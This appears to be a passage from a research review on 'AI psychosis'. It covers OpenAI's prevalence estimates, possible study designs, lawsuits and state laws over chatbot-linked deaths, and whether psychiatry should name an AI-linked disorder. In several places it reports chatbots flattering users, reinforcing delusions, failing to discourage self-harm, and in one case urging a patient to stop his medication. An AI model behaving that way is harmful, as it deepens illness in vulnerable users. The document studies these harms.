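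OpenAI's estimate counts everyone who shows signs in a given week, including people who have had schizophrenia or bipolar disorder for years. At the usual rate, 800 million people would develop only about 4,100 new cases of psychotic illness a week. Even if every new patient showed signs for ten weeks, that would be about 41,000 people at any one time, a small fraction of the estimated 560,000. So unless ChatGPT was causing psychosis on a scale that hospitals could hardly have missed, most of the people in the estimate were already ill, were manic but not psychotic, or were not ill at all.

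Mistakes could account for a large part of the total because the signs are so rare. Suppose that 160,000 of the 800 million users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that OpenAI's system found all of them but also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the other users. It would then flag about 400,000 people by mistake, and more than two-thirds of the 560,000 total would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that its system must accept some false positives to be useful and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, but it does not give the error rate. The system could also miss people, such as users who have learned not to mention their beliefs.

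The estimate still gives a rough idea of how often a chatbot may be answering someone in a crisis, and so how much the quality of its replies matters.

### Studies that could separate cause from coincidence

The easiest improvement would be to ask every new patient the same questions. Au Yeung and colleagues propose a "technological history", which resembles Dohnány and colleagues' list of questions but also covers use at night. Researchers would also need to ask similar people without psychosis. If half of each group had talked to chatbots for hours a day, heavy use would not look like a cause. Even if patients had used chatbots more, that would not prove heavy use was a cause unless the difference appeared in chat logs from before their first symptoms, because early illness can increase chatbot use.

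Recording chatbot use first and then following people over time would be better, but this needs a very large study. Among a million people followed for a year, about 266 would develop psychosis. If a tenth of the million were heavy users, about 27 of those cases would be expected in that group if heavy use had no effect. A doubling of the risk would raise this to 53, which researchers could detect. With 100,000 people, the same doubling would mean about five cases instead of three, which could easily be chance. A study of people who already have mild or brief psychotic symptoms could be much smaller, because a larger share of them develop psychosis, but its results might not apply to people without such symptoms. Au Yeung and colleagues also call for registries of cases, which would help doctors describe the illness, but a registry without a comparison group has the same weakness as a collection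 of case reports.

Chatbot companies could run the strongest test by releasing a less agreeable version of a chatbot to a random half of users first and comparing the two groups. Randomisation would deal with the problem that people who are becoming ill use chatbots more, because such people would be about equally common in both groups. It would also make OpenAI's imperfect detection system more useful, because false alarms should be about as frequent in each group. With ten million users in each group, the system would flag roughly 7,000 people a week in each if the versions had the same effect, and a difference of 400 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

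In such a trial, a more playful chatbot might draw users into writing fantasy stories that the system mistakes for delusions, so researchers would need to check some of the results against the medical records of users who consented. The trial could show that one version leads to more illness on average than another, but not which patients would have stayed well without that version. For a single patient, doctors would still have to rely on weaker clues, such as whether the delusions fade when the person stops using the chatbot.

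## The public alarm, the lawsuits and the new rules

Since 2024, without waiting for trials like these, families have filed lawsuits, states have passed laws and chatbot companies have redesigned products in response to deaths and breakdowns that they connect with chatbots. Parts of the reaction resemble the satanic abuse scare, although chatbots exist and their conversations leave records. Whether the reaction is a moral panic depends on what people fear and what they are asking for.

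### The lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia brought the first American wrongful-death suit against an AI company. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with a character on the app Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, go ahead. The judge was not prepared to rule at that stage that the chatbot's words were protected speech, and she treated the chatbot as a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, so OpenAI has good reason to call ChatGPT a "software based service". Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

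Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's defence that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. Neither point is a full answer, because a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between, and a bad reply is most likely to harm someone already at risk. But his history makes it harder to say what would have happened without ChatGPT.

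Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven users had died by suicide, and that the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. In February 2026 a judge put 12 suits, including the Raines', under joint management, over the Raines' opposition (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The cases have moved slowly, with a judge approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August 2026, a year after the Raines sued (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

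Two suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Her estate is suing in state court, and its lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), describe the case as the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide. Soelberg's own estate is suing in federal court. On 13 April 2026 the judge there refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that the chatbot might have caused the two deaths in different ways, but did not decide whether it had caused either.

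Soelberg's lawyers admit that he had struggled with alcohol and was "more than ready to believe" what ChatGPT told him, but claim that the killings would not have happened without it. American law generally makes a defendant responsible for worsening a vulnerable person's condition, so the estate does not have to show that he was well beforehand. But it does have to persuade a jury about what he would have done without the chatbot, and doctors cannot yet establish this for individual patients.

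By early September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to users or the people around them, as Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. Of these, 37 come from one attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people, so the total overstates the number of separate events. Months before the attack, OpenAI's leaders had discussed warning the police about her violent conversations with ChatGPT, but they closed her account instead, and she opened another.

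### The attorneys general

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and several smaller companies to demand stronger safeguards and more testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Au Yeung and colleagues quote their warning that "sycophantic and delusional GenAI presents a danger to the public, including children". The attorneys general applied the word "delusional" to what chatbots write, not to the people who read it. A company can test its chatbot for delusional replies, as researchers have done with old chat logs, without knowing anything about a user's mental health.

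A month later Kentucky sued Character Technologies, accusing it of leading children to harm themselves. This was the first state suit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant (Miami Herald, *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI over child safety risks*).

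On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI separately. They allege that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, that it misled consumers about safety, and that the chatbot can reinforce delusional thinking. They want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless the company can show that the AI is aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That demand has little to do with mental illness, and the suits seem to have become a way to act on wider worries about AI.

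OpenAI replied that it already had parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and that it would keep improving them.

### New laws and new versions of ChatGPT

Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy in August 2025, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, and to make clear that the chatbot is not human if users might think otherwise. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Congress has been slower to act. Senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors in October 2025, and a month later 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit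 Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

OpenAI changed its product while the lawsuits were in their early stages. Within weeks of the Raines' suit, it announced parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's and receive notifications (eWEEK, *US State Officials Issue AI Giants Ultimatum over Teen Deaths*). In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with tighter restrictions. It also trained its models to respond better to signs of distress, and newer models reinforce delusions less often in tests.

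In 2026 the British mental health charity Mind opened a year-long commission on how AI affects vulnerable people and society in general, a much broader subject than psychosis.

### Whether anyone needed a diagnosis

Most of these measures rest on laws that existed before chatbots.

| Measure | Legal basis | What the plaintiff or regulator must show |
|---|---|---|
| Suits by the Raines and other families | Product liability and negligence | The product was unsafe or the company careless, and this contributed to the harm |
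| State suits against OpenAI | Consumer protection | The company misled the public about safety |
| California's companion law | Safety rules, mainly for children | The operator did not follow the required steps |
| Illinois's therapy law | Licensing of therapists | Someone provided therapy through AI |

Neither the lawsuits nor the new rules require a diagnosis called "AI psychosis". An attorney general can usually win a consumer protection case without proving that any particular person fell ill. In the Raine case, the parents argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). That argument is about the product's design.

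Some lawyers nevertheless use diagnostic names. In the petition to combine the first eight suits, lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs attributed "AI-related delusional disorder", a diagnosis found in no manual, to every user, including Adam Raine, whose family they did not represent. They applied it to teenagers who had died by suicide and to Allan Brooks, the Canadian who believed he had discovered a mathematical theory, although their problems seem to have been very different. The lawyers headed their petition "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", but the judge's order is titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases".

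A diagnosis matters more when the user survived, because the plaintiff must show an injury. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations behind the petition, announced suits for two people who it said had suffered "AI-induced psychosis". Plaintiffs can also use an existing diagnosis. A California man who sued OpenAI in July over delusions that he says ChatGPT deepened relied on his diagnosis of bipolar disorder (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Similarly, railway passengers were winning damages before Erichsen gave his lectures.

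An official diagnosis of "AI-induced psychosis" could distort a trial. The jury has to decide whether the chatbot caused the illness, and an expert who gave that diagnosis would answer that question just by naming the illness. The diagnosis of excited delirium helped defendants in police cases in the same way. A psychosis label would also not help someone like Paul Hebert, who sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to Tech Observer, his complaint concerns psychological harm other than the psychosis alleged in most of the coordinated cases.

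The better argument for an official category is that it would help count cases. Au Yeung and colleagues want regulators to log mental health harms from AI as they log the side effects of medicines. This would be valuable, but doctors can report a suspected reaction to a medicine without a disease named after that medicine, as long as they have an agreed description of what to report.

### Concern and consensus

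Officials and lawyers are plainly showing concern, the first of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five signs of a moral panic. Besides the letter and the lawsuits, several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 as part of an investigation into user safety (Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026)). The American Psychological Association has also responded, publishing an article in its magazine on efforts to protect vulnerable users (American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026)).

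The polls cited in this debate measure beliefs about AI and use of chatbots, not public alarm. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10 to 20 per cent of American adults said AI systems were already conscious. That belief might make some users more likely to trust a chatbot that claims to love them. A 2025 Common Sense Media survey found that almost three-quarters of American teenagers had used chatbots as companions. Neither poll shows how far alarm has spread beyond the people who write about chatbots, treat patients or file lawsuits.

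There is a consensus about safeguards, but not about illness. The December letter had support from both parties, but in October 2026 only eight states joined the coordinated suits, seven of them with Republican attorneys general. In 2023, 42 attorneys general had taken Meta to court, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The lower number does not prove that the other attorneys general thought the danger was small, because some states may prefer to negotiate or wait.

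Psychiatrists differ about how chatbots contribute to psychosis, but few deny that they can make it worse. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, reported in the summer of 2025 that he had treated 12 patients whose recent psychosis had worsened during obsessive chatbot use. Many already had risk factors such as mental illness, drug use, pregnancy or an infection. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse* quotes him as saying that AI "isn't causing psychosis" but is accelerating it. He compared it with cigarettes, which do not give every smoker lung cancer. But cigarettes do cause lung cancer, so the comparison undermines his claim that AI isn't a cause. If chatbots raise the risk of psychosis in the same way, they are one of its causes.

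### Hostility

People angry about chatbots mainly blame the companies. Iowa's attorney general accused OpenAI of "hurting kids" and lying, and said ChatGPT was posing as a "fake friend". Tech Justice Law's director accused OpenAI of treating the public like guinea pigs. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the survivors of the Tumbler Ridge attack sued Altman as well as OpenAI and say executives put the company's image before public safety.

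Some of this language is excessive, but its targets are real companies that designed and sold the product. The parents and day-care workers accused in the satanic abuse scare had no such connection with the alleged cults. OpenAI can also answer its critics in public and in court, and it has far more power than Cohen's mods and rockers.

Users also get some of the blame, though less openly. In its defence in the Raine case, OpenAI points to the boy's earlier risk factors. This is a legitimate argument about causation, but other families may hear it as a claim that a vulnerable person is responsible for what a chatbot told him. The slang use of "AI psychosis" for foolish enthusiasm also makes users a target.

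### Disproportion

The best short argument that the alarm is disproportionate is that the wave of patients Torous expected never came. The Vanderbilt records support this argument. Sakata's 12 patients are consistent with both, because they were a relatively small fraction of the people he treated.

The lawyers who petitioned to combine the suits clearly exaggerated when they wrote that ChatGPT poses "serious, life-threatening risks to a significant percentage of the U.S. population". Even 1 per cent would be more than three million people, and the petition described eight. They also stated as fact that chatbots can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users, which researchers suspect but have not shown.

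The best-known lawsuits concern about 20 deaths, including those in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI has also estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million people in 2025, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Like the company's estimate for psychosis, that figure cannot show that ChatGPT put them in danger. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, more than 100,000 of 1.2 billion users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have talked to one beforehand.

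The number of deaths therefore cannot show how dangerous chatbots are, but the conversations can be checked for dangerous replies. Tests have shown that many models reinforce delusions and sometimes fail to discourage self-harm. Asking a company to fix that is proportionate even if the replies lead to only a few deaths. A ban on chatbots for all adults would need much stronger evidence.

### Volatility

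The alarm over chatbots rose quickly and had not clearly faded by late 2026. Lawsuits against OpenAI grew from one in August 2025 to 12 by February 2026 and more than 50 by September. In November a North Carolina man alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled his wife's delusions about him and helped her plan to murder him (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* counted this as the tenth homicide that people had accused the chatbot of abetting.

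Lawsuits are a poor measure of public interest because lawyers often file them months or years after an event, and courts take longer still to decide them. The number of lawsuits could keep rising after most newspapers had lost interest.

Public alarm has moved to new subjects faster than it has grown or faded. In the summer of 2025, the typical story was about an adult who thought he was a prophet or a great mathematician. A year later, the states suing OpenAI put harm to children first, and the largest group of private suits concerned a school shooting. This roughly fits Orben's cycle of technology panics, in which public attention moves on before researchers have answered the earlier question.

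The reaction as a whole is not a moral panic. It involves real concern and some extreme language, but it centres on an identifiable product and its main demands are fairly modest. One part of the reaction does fit moral panic theory, which is the fear that chatbots are making large numbers of healthy people psychotic. That fear goes well beyond the evidence, although researchers may still find a smaller effect.

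### Who benefits from the alarm

The best defence of the alarm is that it brought changes faster than research or the courts could. OpenAI announced parental controls within weeks of the first suit against it, while the Raines still had no verdict more than a year later, and a study might need a million people to detect a doubled risk of psychosis. If the fears turn out to be exaggerated, a break reminder or a less flattering chatbot will have done users very little harm. Sakata similarly says that people add seat belts to cars instead of banning cars.

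OpenAI withdrew its most flattering version of GPT-4o before "ChatGPT psychosis" reached the headlines, so public alarm did not cause every change. But the later changes, especially those for teenagers, followed lawsuits and official pressure too closely to be a coincidence.

The opposing argument is that the public alarm protects the wrong people. Only two of the eight users in the first petition were under 18. Parental controls would not have helped Soelberg, or Ms. A, who was 26. Politicians may choose to protect children even where most of the known patients with AI-associated delusions are adults, because protecting children is easier to agree on than restricting adults.

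The alarm may also discourage people from seeking help, as Nielsen and Osler fear. Some coverage uses the label loosely. Slow Boring's article about people in psychiatric hospitals begins with a woman who relied on ChatGPT to interpret a man's feelings and was disappointed, though the writer acknowledges that she was never psychotic. Torous thinks this loose use drowns out the stories of people whose illness a chatbot may really have caused.

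Requiring companies to alert the police is riskier. The Tumbler Ridge suits concern explicit descriptions of mass violence, and a narrow duty to report those may be reasonable. If companies also reported strange beliefs, they would send police to people having a psychotic episode, most of whom are not violent. Some users would learn to hide their delusions from the chatbot as well as from their families.

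The conversations themselves would be a better target. Torous names three warning signs: conversations thousands of messages long, a belief that the chatbot is sentient, and perhaps the use of voice instead of text. A company could check for all three and respond without deciding whether an adult user is ill, for instance by starting a new conversation or having the chatbot refuse to play a conscious being. OpenAI's break reminders are a small step in this direction, but a user who believes he is on a divine mission can click to continue.

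## Conditions for a valid or a harmful AI-linked diagnosis

Courts, legislators and companies have acted without an AI-linked diagnosis, but psychiatrists still have to decide whether to create one. At least one old name, "monomania", has already come back. Olisaeloka and colleagues include it among the terms writers now use for delusions linked to chatbots.

### The cases side by side

| Diagnosis | First evidence | Who gained from the label | What it grouped patients by | What ended or saved it | Where the patients went |
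|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monomania | Esquirol's asylum patients, then murder trials | Psychiatrists who wanted a role in court | One fixed idea or impulse | Criticism from other psychiatrists | Delusional disorder, schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder and others |
| Railway spine | Erichsen's reports on train passengers | Passengers suing railway companies | Illness after an accident, with no visible injury | Doctors failed to find the spinal damage | Probably PTSD and functional neurological disorder |
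| Neurasthenia | Beard's accounts of exhausted patients | Patients who wanted help without shame | A long, open list of complaints | Its vagueness | Depression and anxiety disorders |
| Multiple personality | Scattered case reports, then *Sybil* | Specialist therapists and hospital units | Separate identities and gaps in memory | A new name and a more cautious description | Mostly dissociative identity disorder |
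| Excited delirium | Seven deaths under restraint after cocaine use | Police forces and the maker of the Taser | Agitation, then a death no autopsy could explain | Medical associations rejected it and some states banned it | The drug, illness or restraint that caused the death |
| Gaming disorder | A parody of the DSM, then surveys of volunteers | Clinics and people seeking treatment | Lost control over a behaviour | WHO adopted a narrower definition | Still diagnosed |
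| Shared psychosis | Lasègue and Falret's pairs | No obvious group | Closeness to a deluded person | Many companions turned out to be ill themselves | The companion's own diagnosis, such as schizophrenia |
| Substance-induced psychosis | Patients who fell ill after taking a drug | Clinicians choosing a treatment | Recent drug use | Doctors can measure the drug and watch for recovery without it | Still diagnosed |
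| "AI psychosis" | Press stories, then case reports | Plaintiffs, campaigners and journalists | Involvement of a chatbot | Undecided | Mostly schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or unspecified psychosis |

No pattern of rise and fall fits all of these diagnoses. Gaming disorder began with a joke and is now in the ICD, while monomania disappeared even though Esquirol had a large collection of patients. Someone gained from nearly every label, whether or not it lasted, so a motive is a reason to check the evidence but does not show that a diagnosis is false. Doctors attributed both railway spine and substance-induced psychosis to an outside event, but only the second diagnosis survived, largely because doctors can test for the drug.

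These cases are also a biased sample, because historians tend to study disputed diagnoses. Lasègue, who helped to name folie à deux, also published one of the first accounts of anorexia nervosa, in 1873. He based it on only a handful of patients, yet anorexia is now in both manuals. The table therefore cannot be used to estimate how often diagnoses that begin with case reports fail.

### Arguments for and against recognition

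In August 2026, Au Yeung and colleagues asked whether AI-associated psychosis should be a distinct clinical entity. They gave arguments on both sides and left the question open, but wanted doctors, companies and regulators to act without waiting for an answer.

Their case for recognition is mostly practical. A name would prompt clinicians to ask about chatbots, and agreed criteria would let researchers count cases consistently. Health services might then develop treatment guidelines, support groups and hotlines. Companies would find the problem harder to ignore, and patients might more easily convince doctors and insurers that they needed help.

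Earlier diagnoses suggest that codes and criteria can help researchers. Deaths from excited delirium were hard to count without an ICD code, and the DSM's trial criteria for gaming disorder gave researchers a definition to test. But naming a condition also changes how many cases doctors find, as it did with multiple personality, so a rise in AI-linked diagnoses after official recognition would be hard to interpret.

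The hope of better treatment is a weaker reason to create a diagnosis, because there is no special treatment yet for guidelines to recommend, and clinics treated compulsive gamers without an official diagnosis.

Au Yeung and colleagues also argue these patients may look different from others with psychosis. Hallucinations are rare in the published reports. Some people withdraw from friends while socializing intensely with a chatbot, whereas people with schizophrenia more often lose interest in company altogether. Some willingly let the chatbot make their decisions, but a person with schizophrenia may feel an outside force is controlling them against their will.

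If studies confirmed this pattern, it would be a good reason for a separate diagnosis. But Au Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that the redirected sociability and the willing deference come partly from their own ideas about the cases. Ms. A, the patient Pierre and colleagues described, does not fit the pattern well, because her speech and thinking were also disturbed.

However, Au Yeung and colleagues point out that psychiatrists already record stresses that help bring on an episode, and could record chatbot use the same way. The history of shared psychosis supports this argument, since doctors lost little when the manuals dropped that diagnosis.

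Au Yeung and colleagues also fear that a label about psychosis would hide other problems, such as mania, eating disorders and the repeated reassurance-seeking of obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of news reports, supports this concern. It found that the reports mentioned suicidal thoughts and behaviour more often than any other outcome. Neurasthenia also put people who needed different treatment under one name.

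The table gives less support to their warning about stigma. Neurasthenia spared some patients the shame of a mental illness, and an AI-linked name might do the same by putting part of the blame on a product. The name could also make people hide their attachment to a chatbot, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Most of the benefits on their list need only a shared definition and a way of reporting cases, while most of the dangers come from creating an official disorder or choosing a name that implies too much. Psychiatrists could therefore accept much of the case for recognition without adding a disorder to the diagnostic manuals.

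### Conditions for validity

Robins and Guze's tests, together with the history of the drug-induced diagnoses, suggest four conditions that an AI-linked diagnosis should meet.

The definition should not depend on what the delusion is about. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, the final version of the Vanderbilt study (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), comes close to meeting this condition because it excluded patients who merely had delusions about AI. But it counted only chatbot use that made the psychosis worse, and raters had to infer that causal link from the notes. A better definition would use things a clinician can observe, such as a new or worsening delusion and dated messages in which a chatbot endorsed it.

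Clinicians should also agree on who has the condition. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts collected by a support group, the Human Line Project. About half came from people who believed a chatbot had harmed their mental health, and the rest from relatives, partners and friends. Two clinicians rated each account. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.52 on whether the person had delusions, but only 0.35 on whether this was a new mental illness and on whether the person had recovered.

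Agreement of 0.52 is slightly better than the 0.46 for schizophrenia in the DSM-5 field trials, but the two are hard to compare. Both clinicians read the same text, which makes agreement easier than after separate interviews, but the accounts were short and written by members of the public, which makes agreement harder. The low agreement on whether the illness was new is a bigger problem, because a doctor who does not know whether a patient was already ill cannot tell whether a chatbot triggered the illness or worsened it.

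The Vanderbilt raters agreed 86.1 per cent of the time. If that figure refers to sorting the 73 patients into the study's three groups, they would have agreed on about 35 per cent by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.79. That kappa is high, but the raters belonged to one research team and read the same notes. Nobody has yet tested whether independent clinicians who interview the same patient would agree on an AI-linked diagnosis, so the evidence does not meet this condition.

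A separate disorder should also have a course, outcome or treatment response that differs from those of existing disorders. Bergson and colleagues found 28 patients with seven different main diagnoses. Eight had unspecified psychosis, seven had schizophrenia, seven had bipolar disorder, and the remaining six had four other conditions. Their earlier hospital stays, medication and suicide attempts did not differ significantly from those of the comparison groups. These groups were too small to rule out moderate differences, and the researchers did not follow the patients afterwards.

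Morrin and colleagues found that eight of the 185 survey accounts mentioned recovery and 30 mentioned continuing symptoms, so the outcomes of most of the others are unknown.

Some doctors expect AI-linked delusions to respond differently to treatment. In an interview for the National Academy of Medicine, the psychiatrist Ragy Girgis says that treatment should start with limiting the patient's time with the chatbot. He thinks this can work while the patient still has some doubt, but that a delusion held with complete conviction is irreversible. No trial supports either claim, and the second is too strong. Ms. A's delusions cleared within a week in hospital, and people with acute and transient psychotic disorder recover by definition.

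One case shows that asking about a chatbot can change treatment. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man in his first episode of psychosis who improved little after six weeks on an antipsychotic. He had been spending most evenings with a chatbot. According to the summary in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026), the chatbot told him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him not to take his medicine. The treatment had seemed to fail because he was not taking it. He improved on a long-acting injection, with education about his illness and more contact with people. His doctors needed to know about the chatbot, but they could treat him under the ordinary diagnosis.

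Finally, if chatbots cause the illness, it should worsen with exposure and ease when the person stops using them. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed young American adults in July 2025 and measured early signs of psychosis with a standard questionnaire. Among those who had used generative AI, 22 per cent of the higher-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The length of their sessions did not clearly differ, though few people in either group reported long ones. Because the survey was done only once, it cannot show whether the frequent use or the signs of psychosis came first.

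Hours of use may also be the wrong measure of exposure. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled how delusional content builds up in conversations and found that the strongest influence was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages, ahead of its tendency to echo the user. If that is right, the important exposure is the amount of delusional text already in the conversation. Starting a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off should weaken the effect, which researchers could easily test.

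The evidence on withdrawal is poor, because Ms. A and Shah and Morrin's patient both improved while their medication and sleep were also changing. Even good evidence on this last condition would not by itself justify a new diagnosis, since a chatbot could worsen schizophrenia or bipolar disorder without creating a separate illness.

### Conditions for harm

A diagnosis could also do harm, especially if its name includes a cause, because a careful definition does not help readers who see only the name. Bergson and colleagues judged that a chatbot had triggered new symptoms in only three of their 28 patients. The writer who reported the study for Psychiatric News noted that chatbots rarely set off new symptoms, but still called the illness "AI-induced psychosis".

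Circular criteria would also be harmful, as they were with excited delirium. For example, the Vanderbilt cases cannot be evidence that chatbots worsen psychosis, because the researchers included only patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen.

Abesadze and colleagues write that they examined 35 clinical cases, but the 35 are publications. Their table lists a conceptual article, an expert opinion and a review of press reports as "cases" alongside individual patients. A later writer who cites the total could easily count these publications as patients.

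Another danger is that people could use an AI-linked diagnosis in court before it has been tested, as they did with excited delirium. A family might use it against a company, or a defendant in a murder trial might use it as Cornier's lawyers used monomania.

The diagnosis could also include ordinary attachment to AI. In the survey by Buck and Maheux, 37 per cent of the young adults who had used generative AI regarded it as a companion. These people had somewhat higher scores for early signs of psychosis, but most of them were presumably well, so attachment is probably a poor criterion. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, suggest treating heavy chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that can interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. That separates dependence from delusions, but the criteria would need as much scrutiny as those for gaming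 disorder.

Believing that a chatbot is conscious would also be a poor criterion. Morrin and colleagues found this belief in 47 of the 102 accounts that clearly described delusions, but many American adults without any mental illness hold it.

Patients may also learn the label from the press or from a chatbot. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that people could come to interpret their experiences through a label they first saw online, as patients with multiple personality did with one from books and television. The Human Line Project's form for relatives offered "psychosis" and "delusions" as boxes to tick and asked whether the person had said the AI was conscious, so the answers partly reflect the questions.

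Morrin and colleagues also found that most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. GPT-4o was at its most flattering then, but the headlines appeared in the same period, so the dates cannot separate the effect of the product from that of publicity. Learning the label can also be useful, because someone who has read about chatbot delusions may recognise the pattern sooner and ask for help.

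### What happens if a hospital screens everyone

Even a diagnosis that met all the conditions for validity could mislead doctors if they looked for it in the wrong people. Suppose a hospital gave every mental health patient a test for "AI psychosis" with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Few psychiatric questionnaires are this accurate. With the Vanderbilt figures of 215,712 patients and 28 true cases, the results would be:

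True cases found: 28 × 0.90 ≈ 25

False alarms: 215,684 × 0.01 ≈ 2,157

Share of flagged patients who have the condition: 25 ÷ 2,182 ≈ 1.1%

About 87 patients would receive a positive result for every one who had the condition. The hospital probably missed some cases, but even if the true number were 280, only about one in ten patients who tested positive would have it. With 28 cases, the test would need a specificity of about 99.99 per cent for half of its positive results to be correct.

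Real questionnaires do much worse. The one Buck and Maheux used put 28 per cent of participants in the higher-risk group, far more than will ever develop psychosis. Its designers meant it to identify people who need a proper assessment, and a positive result should lead only to that assessment.

The same imaginary test would work much better on patients who were already psychotic. Suppose a chatbot was involved in the illness of 50 out of 1,000 such patients. The test would find 45 of them and wrongly flag about ten others, so roughly four in five positive results would be correct. Nobody knows the real share, but asking patients who already have symptoms is better than screening everyone.

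### What the owners of the manuals have said

Neither the American Psychiatric Association nor the WHO appears to have taken a position in 2026 on an AI-linked diagnosis. The psychiatric association did not mention chatbots when it announced its plans for the DSM in January. Its newspaper, Psychiatric News, uses "AI psychosis" in headlines but also prints a notice that its content does not necessarily reflect the association's views.

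The WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) describes an online workshop that Delft University of Technology held in January with WHO support. More than 30 experts recommended that governments, health systems and industry recognise the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern. They also wanted companies and regulators to monitor long-term effects such as emotional dependence. They did not propose a new category for the ICD.

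### Options short of a new disorder

Doctors can start asking about chatbots now. Au Yeung and colleagues propose a technological history that covers how much and when the patient uses a chatbot, whether its replies have influenced important decisions, and what happens when the patient stops using it. Olisaeloka and colleagues add that doctors should ask whether use clusters around sleeplessness, intoxication or stress.

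*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, points out that patients may admit to using a chatbot without revealing what they told it. Doctors should therefore ask to read some of the conversation, with the patient's consent. Asking takes little effort and requires no new criteria, and it might have explained the 19-year-old's apparent treatment failure sooner.

Another option is a specifier on an existing diagnosis. The DSM already has one for mood episodes that begin during pregnancy or soon after birth, which records the timing without claiming that childbirth caused the illness. A specifier such as "with prominent chatbot involvement" could do the same for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a brief psychosis, which would suit the mixed diagnoses at Vanderbilt. This would be the best form for an AI-linked category if one enters the manuals, but adding it now would be premature. Researchers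 would first have to show that clinicians apply it consistently and that it provides useful information about treatment or relapse.

The American Psychiatric Association could also list the condition for further study in Section III of the DSM, but it might go no further. Internet gaming disorder has stayed there since 2013. On 2 December 2026, Psychiatric News (2026) reported that the DSM's steering committee was inviting comments on moving a simplified version of a 2013 model of personality disorders from Section III to the main part of the manual. Many researchers treated the trial criteria for gaming disorder as settled, so a listing should wait until AI-linked criteria have passed some tests.

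A consensus research definition would be a better next step. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They want psychiatrists, AI researchers and people with experience of the problem to take part.

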